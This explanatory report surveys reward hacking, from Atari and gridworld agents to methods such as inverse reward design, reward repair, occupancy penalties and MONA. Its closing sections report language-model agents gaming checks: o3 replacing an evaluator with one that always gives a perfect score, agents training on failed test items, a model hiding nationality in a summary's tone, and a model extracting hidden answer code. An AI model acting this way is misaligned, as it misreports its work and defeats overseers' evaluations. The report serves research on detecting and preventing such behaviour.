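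The table gives the results for Pixl2R. The numbers measure how consistently agents completed the subtasks, not points in the game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

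Huang and colleagues report large improvements over the unrepaired language reward. But adding the repaired reward to a novelty bonus had mixed results compared with using the bonus alone. It helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid, and nearly halved the result in Crafter. The pattern was the same with the other reward model.

Language models can also act as judges, choosing the better of two situations as a person would, but agents can exploit these judges too. NetHack agents trained on the score had camped on the early levels, and a judge with some knowledge of the game might be expected to prefer real progress. Dharna and colleagues include a NetHack agent, trained on a language model's preferences, that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. Like the claw in front of the camera, the agent changed how things looked instead of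 doing the task.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers don't have to throw away a written reward because it has a flaw. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating it as evidence about the goal. They assume that the designer had a particular environment in mind and chose a reward that produces good behaviour there. For each possible goal, the probability that the designer would have written this reward is proportional to

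exp(β × G)

where G is the return, measured by that goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities around, to give the probability of each goal given the reward that the designer wrote.

Suppose a designer tests a boat-racing reward on a course without a lagoon, where boats that hit more targets also tend to win. A reward for targets produces good racing there, so it is good evidence for either of two goals, scoring points or winning. Now the boat enters a course with a lagoon. If circling scores 20 per cent more points than finishing, and the best available result for each goal counts as 100, the choices look like this:

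| Behaviour | If the goal is points | If the goal is winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in the lagoon | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishing the race | 83 | 100 | 83 |

An agent finishes the race if it chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of cautious planning, judging each plan by its worst outcome across a sample of goals that were likely given the evidence.

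They tested it in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map had grass, dirt and a target, and the test maps also had lava, which the written reward didn't mention. An agent that took the reward literally often walked through the lava. The cautious agent avoided it, because a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map. In a version modelled on reward hacking, two sensors agreed on the original map, but on the new one lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The cautious agent went to the target that both sensors identified.

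The method worked reliably when the program could identify each type of ground. It did much worse when a classifier trained without examples of lava first sorted the ground into familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Caution also has a drawback, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too.

The assumption about the designer's environment severely limits what inverse reward design could do for Atari games. The method protects against surprises that appear after the designer has checked the reward, such as a new course, but not against a loophole that was already there. OpenAI trained its boat on the course that contained the lagoon, so a program that took that course as the one the designers had in mind would treat the circling as evidence of what they wanted. The loops in Montezuma's Revenge likewise exist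 in the game for which researchers chose the score as the reward.

The calculation also needs information that a designer may not have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists three inputs: the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have written instead, and a model of how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If none of the goals under consideration is close to the designer's real goal, the method can't find it.

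### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also start with a written reward, but they correct it after watching what it produces. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g to the reward for each move:

repaired reward = written reward + g

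In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward. An annotator then chooses between a whole run by the agent and one by a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or an imitation of human experts. The program fits g to these choices and starts the next round.

A correction can give the preferred run the higher reward either by raising its reward or by lowering the other run's. PBRR favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high. It penalises large corrections to the preferred run, and to both runs if the written reward already ranked them correctly. These penalties fade over the rounds so that PBRR can still correct a written reward that was too low.

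Suppose one boat circles for 120 points, 60 of them from targets in the lagoon worth 1 point each, and another finishes the race with 100. The annotator prefers the boat that finishes. Taking half a point off each lagoon target reduces the circling boat's total to 90 and leaves rewards on the rest of the course unchanged. If the retrained boat still circles, the next round can lower the lagoon rewards again. But the correction depends only on the current move, so it reduces the reward for the first pass through the lagoon as much as for the tenth, unless the game's state records which targets the boat has already hit.

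Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known reward hacks. In one, self-driving cars maximised the average speed on a motorway by blocking the slip road so that nobody could join. In another, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes could visit a sprinkler that made them all look watered. PBRR matched or beat every competing method in all four tasks. Those methods included learning a reward from comparisons alone and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. PBRR improved on the reference policy every time, and still matched or beat its competitors when that policy was random.

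These results are averages over only three runs, and a program answered the comparisons using the true reward. The researchers say that getting enough answers from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. They also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers for every possible pair of runs, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. In the tomato garden, the reference policy watered only some of the plants, so an agent that did the same would satisfy the guarantee.

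A repaired reward can also fail later, as the frozen reward models did in Atari. Longer training on the final reward gave equal or better results in the traffic task and in a simulated pandemic. In the fourth task, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, performance eventually got worse.

### How much work each method takes

| Method | What people provide | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | Judgements throughout training, about five hours for an Atari game | People can recognise good play in a clip of a second or two |
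| Comparisons with demonstrations | Up to nine hours of judgements, plus some expert play | The same, and an expert can already do the task |
| Vision-language model | A walkthrough and labelled examples of expert play | Play that resembles an instruction has carried it out |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward and the environment it was meant for | The reward works well in that environment |
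| Reward repair | A written reward, a reference policy and judgements of whole runs | People can judge long runs, and the reference policy makes a useful contrast |

Inverse reward design takes the least human work because it needs no judgements. Reward repair needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but each comparison is more work for the annotator. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so they used the shortest clips that people could understand quickly.

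Short clips make it hard to notice that an agent is repeating a loop. Two seconds of a boat hitting a target look like good racing, and an annotator has to watch for much longer to see that the boat isn't advancing along the course. But a full Atari game can last almost two hours, so comparing two would take nearly four hours, or 22 minutes at ten times normal speed, while the contractors who compared short clips needed a few seconds.

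## Can an imperfect reward be made safe to optimise?

An imperfect reward can be made only partly safe to optimise. If an agent can follow any policy, almost every proxy reward allows some change in behaviour that raises the proxy but harms the goal. Designers can limit the damage by stopping training early, keeping the agent close to a policy that already behaves well, or preventing it from planning far ahead. Each method reduces performance somewhat, and all three have problems in Montezuma's Revenge.

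### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat the intended goal as a second reward function, the true reward. Let P(π) be the expected proxy return of a policy π, and T(π) its expected true return. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent can switch from some policy π to another policy π′ so that

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

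If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The answer depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Suppose a designer wants an agent to explore a fortress but rewards it with points, and the agent has three policies:

| Policy | Rooms explored (true reward) | Points (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| A: explore and collect treasure | 10 | 10 |
| B: explore and collect nothing | 8 | 0 |
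| C: stand still | 0 | 0 |

These rewards are unhackable because ranking policies by points never puts two of them in the wrong order. Switching to A from B or C raises both numbers, and switching between B and C leaves the points unchanged, even though B and C differ.

The same two rewards become hackable if the agent can also toss a coin before each game, playing A on heads and C on tails. On average it then explores 5 rooms and earns 5 points, so an agent that switches from B to this mixture gains 5 points but explores 3 fewer rooms. Mixing B and C in any proportion doesn't cause this problem, because all those mixtures earn zero points.

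Skalse and colleagues studied the set of all stochastic policies, which choose each action at random with probabilities that depend on the current state. They proved that two rewards are unhackable over this set only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The true reward plus a potential-based helper reward meets the first condition. A constant reward meets the second, but an agent can't learn anything from it. The result holds for any game with finitely many states and actions.

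The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how many times, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The reward function sets the weights. If two reward functions rank some policies differently, some small change in these counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the agent can still make small adjustments within that group.

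Skalse and colleagues showed that when the set of policies is finite, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer still has to find it.

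Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, and either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen gives an unhackable proxy. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because the robot would earn more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

Even a perfect reward would not be safe to optimise if the agent trained in a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to a simulator that ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the paper found no equivalent of the guarantee for finite sets.

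Hackability doesn't measure how likely an agent is to find a harmful policy, or how much harm that policy would do. A loss of a thousandth of a point makes a proxy hackable just as total failure does. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice.

### Do stronger agents hack more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether agents find more harmful policies as they become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

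| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | What happened to the true reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt fall |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No fall |
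| Pandemic | No political cost | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | No fall |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Fall, but not abrupt |

In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, small networks let cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks blocked the slip road instead, which raised the average speed but made the average journey longer. A designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning that larger ones would do this.

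In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but the agents still increased the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

Other ways of making an agent more capable gave similar results. When Pan and colleagues let the agent in the traffic task control acceleration more precisely, the proxy return stayed about the same but the true return fell. The effect can also depend on how capability is increased. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave smooth flying too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true return, but longer training did, after a period in which both returns rose.

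When Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving without shooting, larger networks usually flew better and scored more points. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of a level while the game carried on, so they survived without flying. Pan and colleagues also cite an earlier report of agents looping to collect small repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

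They tried to detect the harmful policies by comparing each policy's choice of actions with that of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 per cent on an accuracy measure in at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50.

These 2022 experiments used specially designed proxies, so the share that failed is weak evidence of how often proxies fail in general. More capable agents also find more ways to earn reward without exploiting loopholes, as Go-Explore did in Montezuma's Revenge once it could finish levels quickly.

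### Stopping before the goal suffers

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues ran a later, broader test in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards, some very similar and others barely related. They varied how strongly the policy favoured actions with a high proxy return, from almost random play to the best possible policy for the proxy, instead of enlarging the network. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell.

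Their explanation treats each visit count as a coordinate, so every policy is a point in a space with many dimensions. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return.

Suppose the policy starts inside the solid and training moves it in the direction of the proxy reward. The true return rises too, as long as the angle θ between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go any further that way. It can still gain proxy return by sliding along the face, but this may lower the true return. Each time it reaches another face it has to turn again, so it gains less proxy return for each unit of distance and is more likely to lose true return.

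Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training before the first move for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖proxy‖

where ‖proxy‖ is the length of the arrow that represents the proxy, counting only directions in which policies can differ. If that length is 1 and θ is at most 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose three successive moves would gain 1, 0.7 and 0.4 points per unit of distance. Training stops before the third, which points about 66 degrees away from the proxy. A true reward 30 degrees away on the other side would be 96 degrees from that move, so its return would fall.

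The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if the actual one is still rising. The designer also has to supply an upper limit for θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if that limit is too low.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the rule would stop training much too early. An agent looking for its first key can change its behaviour a great deal without earning a point, so its gain per unit of distance is zero, which is below the threshold. If training stopped there, the agent would never leave the first room, which would prevent it from exploiting the middle-room bug but also from finishing the level. The method assumes that gains shrink steadily as training continues, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge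 that it may stop at a poor policy when this assumption fails.

The calculation would also be difficult because it needs visit counts for the game's states and actions. Researchers could estimate these counts from recordings, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may be resource-intensive and inaccurate.

A simpler approach is to save the policy at intervals and keep the version that finishes the most levels. This works only if the agent plays well before it discovers the loop. The agent can reach the middle-room bug before the end of the first level, so there may be no good earlier version to keep.

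### Staying near a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a *base policy* that the designer already considers acceptable. They call a reward a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Average speed qualifies in the traffic task because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this definition is less strict than Skalse's. Most reversals between pairs of policies don't count as hacking under it, only optimisation that leaves the designer worse off than the base policy did.

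Let μ(s,a) be the share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀(s,a) the share for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

(average proxy reward per step) − λ√χ²

where χ², a measure of how much the two policies' behaviour differs, is

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1

The sum covers every state-action pair. The theory suggests setting λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward therefore needs a smaller penalty.

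To see how this could discourage a loop, suppose opening a door and using a bug both earn 1 point, but the designer cares only about doors. The base policy opens a door on 1 per cent of its steps and uses the bug on 0.1 per cent. The correlation is then about 0.95 and λ is about 0.032. The table treats everything else the agent does as a single activity and ignores discounting.

| Policy | Steps opening doors | Steps using the bug | Points per step | Penalty | Points minus penalty |
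|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| More doors | 5% | 0% | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| More use of the bug | 0% | 5% | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

The two new policies earn the same number of points. The second receives a much larger penalty because the base policy hardly ever uses the bug, and its total is lower than the base policy's.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if a policy's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, its true reward is also higher than the base policy's. The proof applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

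The ORPO algorithm estimates the penalty with a second neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The penalty is larger for behaviour that is common under the new policy and rare under the base policy. ORPO alternates between training this network and training the agent.

A common alternative is to compare the two policies' actions in each state, ignoring how often they reach it. In the diabetes task, an agent can give slightly less insulin each time and still appear close to the base policy. The small differences add up, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the states reached accounts for this drift directly.

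Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods in three of the environments Pan and colleagues used and in the tomato garden with the misleading sprinkler. They also ran a test with a language model. The table shows the true reward in the first four tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
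| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. With the penalty on states and actions, agents closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the base policy and agents trained on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only about a ninth in the pandemic task.

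Each number is the median of five runs at whichever penalty strength gave the best result. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way, so the results are somewhat optimistic. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions.

Montezuma's Revenge lacks an obvious base policy. An untrained agent rarely reaches even the first key, let alone the later rooms. If it spent one step in a trillion in a particular room, a new policy that spent 1 per cent of its time there would have a √χ² of about 10,000 from that room alone. In practice, the second network would have no examples of the base policy in that room. The penalty would discourage the agent from exploring new rooms as well as from using loops.

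A designer could start with a policy that imitates an expert player. If the expert never jumped onto the skull's platform with a key, the penalty for exploiting the middle-room bug would be very large. But the penalty would also discourage good play that the expert never demonstrated. Salimans and Chen's human demonstration, for example, stopped before the end of level three. Whether the penalty allowed progress beyond that point would depend partly on whether the second network could distinguish the later levels from the earlier ones.

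### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the fall in true return was less severe when they trained short-sighted agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a method around short-sightedness. An ordinary agent chooses actions for the sake of all the rewards that may follow. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

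and ignores everything it might earn later. The approval comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or a reward model. The agent can still learn a long strategy, but only if the overseer approves of the steps that lead to it.

The method targets multi-step hacks in which no single step is enough on its own. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, after which a camera ends the episode. But it can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

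The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. With a limit of 50 steps, the hack earns at least 1.50 points, while honest play always earns less than 1. An ordinary agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to block the camera. A MONA agent doesn't, because blocking the camera lowers its immediate reward by 0.01 and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Because these figures come from the original runs, they do not independently confirm the result.

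The overseer in this test was unusually well informed, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent sometimes needed to plan several steps ahead to do the task at all. Letting it plan further ahead is a compromise, because agents that could plan far enough ahead went back to blocking the camera.

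Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models that learned to predict whether a move would lead to proper behaviour or to a hack. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned how to hack it either, so this test is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

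Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with language models. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Ordinary training led it to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, but MONA training did not. The hack returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The overseer has to judge in advance whether a step looks sensible, because approval based on results rewards whatever produces them, including a hack.

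MONA would affect the two loops in Montezuma's Revenge differently. Most of the benefit of the treasure room curse comes after the agent triggers it, so a MONA agent would have no reason to trigger it for the later jewels unless the overseer approved. It could still trigger the bug by accident, and would then collect the jewels as they appeared.

The middle-room bug is harder to prevent because Joe earns the points as soon as he touches the skull's platform. An agent on the rope could earn them with one jump, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The overseer might even help sustain the loop by approving each time Joe fetched the key, which is normally sensible. To remove the incentive, the overseer would have to recognise the jump and disapprove of it strongly enough to outweigh the points. The designer could instead ignore the score and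 train the agent on approval alone.

A person also couldn't practically judge every action in the game. Judging each room crossing as one step would be more manageable, but any trick that fitted inside one room would then count as a single step.

A MONA agent is also unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's unexpected move against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, an overseer who didn't know that the first room's key reappears would probably disapprove of an agent that waited nearby for it, even when waiting was the fastest way to finish the level.

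## Do language-model agents exploit rewards in the same way?

Language-model agents exploit automatic scorers for much the same reason that Atari agents exploit game scores, because training favours whatever earns reward. But a language-model agent can often edit the files that produce its score, which an Atari agent limited to joystick actions can't do. Language-model agents can also often describe the task the user intended while doing something else.

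A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands, edit files and read the results. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

### Tests instead of points

In a coding task, test results serve as the score, which is a proxy for whether the program works. In other tasks, the score is a benchmark result or a reward model's rating.

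Some agents also find something like a reward loop. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that could train a model, test it and train it again. Two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, accounted for 24 of the 36 instances of reward hacking. In 22 of those, the agent ran the evaluation, read which test items had failed, wrote training examples to cover them and ran the evaluation again. Each round raised the score without showing that the trained model could handle new questions.

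OpenAI's GPT models hacked less often and usually in a different way, by repeating one training recipe with new random seeds and keeping the best result. If chance variation in the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the recipe's true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. The agent gains less with each repetition, unlike an agent collecting jewels in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge. The cycle of testing and retraining also ends once the model passes every item.

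Whether agents hack a task also depends on the opportunities it gives them. No agent hacked the task based on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the benchmark's checks flagged most runs on another task.

Most known cases don't involve repetition. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tasks in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the evaluation, unlike agents caught in the treasure room curse. In one, o3 had to write a fast program whose output the scorer would compare with a correct answer. Its program found and returned the answer that the scorer had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing. In another, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave a perfect score.

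METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second collection, the model could read the entire scoring function, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. Those tasks were also harder, so METR couldn't isolate the cause.

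An evaluation like this usually gives the model no reward. METR points out that cheating there is evidence of a habit the model probably learned in training, where similar tricks earned reward.

### A boat race in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides the closest parallel to a game loop. It adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that a language model can read each grid as text and choose a move. Some environments have two rewards. The agent trains on the *observed reward*, which is the proxy. The *hidden reward* measures what the designer wants, and the agent never receives it.

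In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden reward measures its progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36 of one 50-step episode. It mentioned the oscillation in its written reasoning but continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead.

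GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24.07. The loop was therefore a poor way to collect reward and is only weak evidence that untrained models game their scores. The prompt also did not mention the goal or the rewards. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, more than half way to the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction.

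A high hidden reward can be misleading too. In a test of whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both rewards, with no comparable gap between the two scores, so training created the gap.

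In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a tile that the designer always wants the agent to avoid, but the tile carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present.

| Model and task | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
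|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Boat Race | about 22 | about 0 | 22 |
| 14 billion, Boat Race | about 22 | about 0 | 22 |
| 7 billion, Absent Supervisor | about 25 | about 10 | 15 |
| 14 billion, Absent Supervisor | about 40 | about 25 | 15 |

The Absent Supervisor figures for the smaller of these two models come from two of its three runs because the other stalled. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the 14-billion-parameter model on both tasks before training had fully settled. Hidden reward rose with model size in Absent Supervisor, so the larger model was better at the real task as well as the proxy, but it still took the shortcut.

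### Why more exploration did not help

Çağatan and Zhao trained the models with GRPO, a method that compares the returns of several episodes played from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better episodes more likely. If every episode contains the loop, the comparison can't favour a lap. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried a full lap in training.

Unlike an untrained Atari agent, these language models could read the grid well enough to reach the nearest reward quickly, so they settled on it before trying anything else.

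Even if the trained models had tried completing a lap, they might have kept looping. They earned about 22 points by looping, only slightly less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps. If all the models faced the same 50-step limit, switching to laps would have gained the trained models about two points, which is a weak incentive to give up a reliable strategy.

The researchers tried several ways to break the pattern:

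- They told the model to consider unexplored regions and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, it explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it as before.
- They let the model read its last ten steps instead of two, so that it could notice repetition. It learned the same strategy.
- They compared individual actions taken from the same position, instead of whole episodes. This didn't help because the training data still contained no examples of the better route.
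- They added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its choices more evenly. A small bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the model produce incoherent text.

The entropy bonus acts on each token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. Completing a lap takes a series of unusual choices, and their probabilities multiply, as they do on the way to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. If a lap takes eight moves and the model makes each onward move one time in ten, it completes a lap once in 100 million attempts. Doubling the chance of each move would raise that to about once in 390,000, still too rare to learn from. The model needs to follow a different route for many moves, and random variation in its wording doesn't make it do that.

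These results come from small models in tiny environments. They show that standard exploration methods can fail, but methods that reward a model for reaching new places, as in Montezuma's Revenge, might still work.

### Describing the task and cheating anyway

OpenAI's CoastRunners agent had no representation of what its designers intended. METR argues that a lack of understanding could explain older cases like this one, but not newer ones.

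After o3 planned the trick with the precomputed answer, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 consistently replied that its exploit was acceptable. On one task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still hacked in most runs. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

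*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. It planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The rate depends on the planted shortcuts, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

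Instructions helped much more in Boat Race, where the model had lacked information about the aim. This suggests that instructions help when they supply missing information, but do little when the model can already identify a trick as unwanted.

An agent may also exploit the reward on a task it could do honestly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models capable of solving its arithmetic puzzles stopped solving them during training and used easy exploits instead. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 agent runs it analysed, often after some legitimate work. A check of the starting files or the final answer can therefore miss the exploit.

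A model's answer after the event doesn't prove that the same judgement influenced its action. But the ability to describe the task changes the risk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs once models can reason about how they are evaluated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's investigators concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

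### How cheating distorts a measurement

METR measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure.

The result can depend mainly on which rule is used. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in two and cheating in four. The table shows its success rate under three rules, alongside the horizons that METR (2026) calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

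| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 67% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 80% | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The highest estimate of the model's abilities is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the estimates robust.

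Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it might have done it honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts, though seemingly neutral, left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Mhammedi and Cohan did something similar with games that showed signs of the treasure room curse.

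The ranking of models changes too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

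The newest models may exploit rewards less than their predecessors. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that reward hacking generally increased from one release to the next across five sets of agent tasks, until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The rates also depend on how many exploits each task allows, so they don't measure a fixed property of a model.

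A lower rate of detected cheating could mean that a model cheats less or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR would want to know which explanation is correct.

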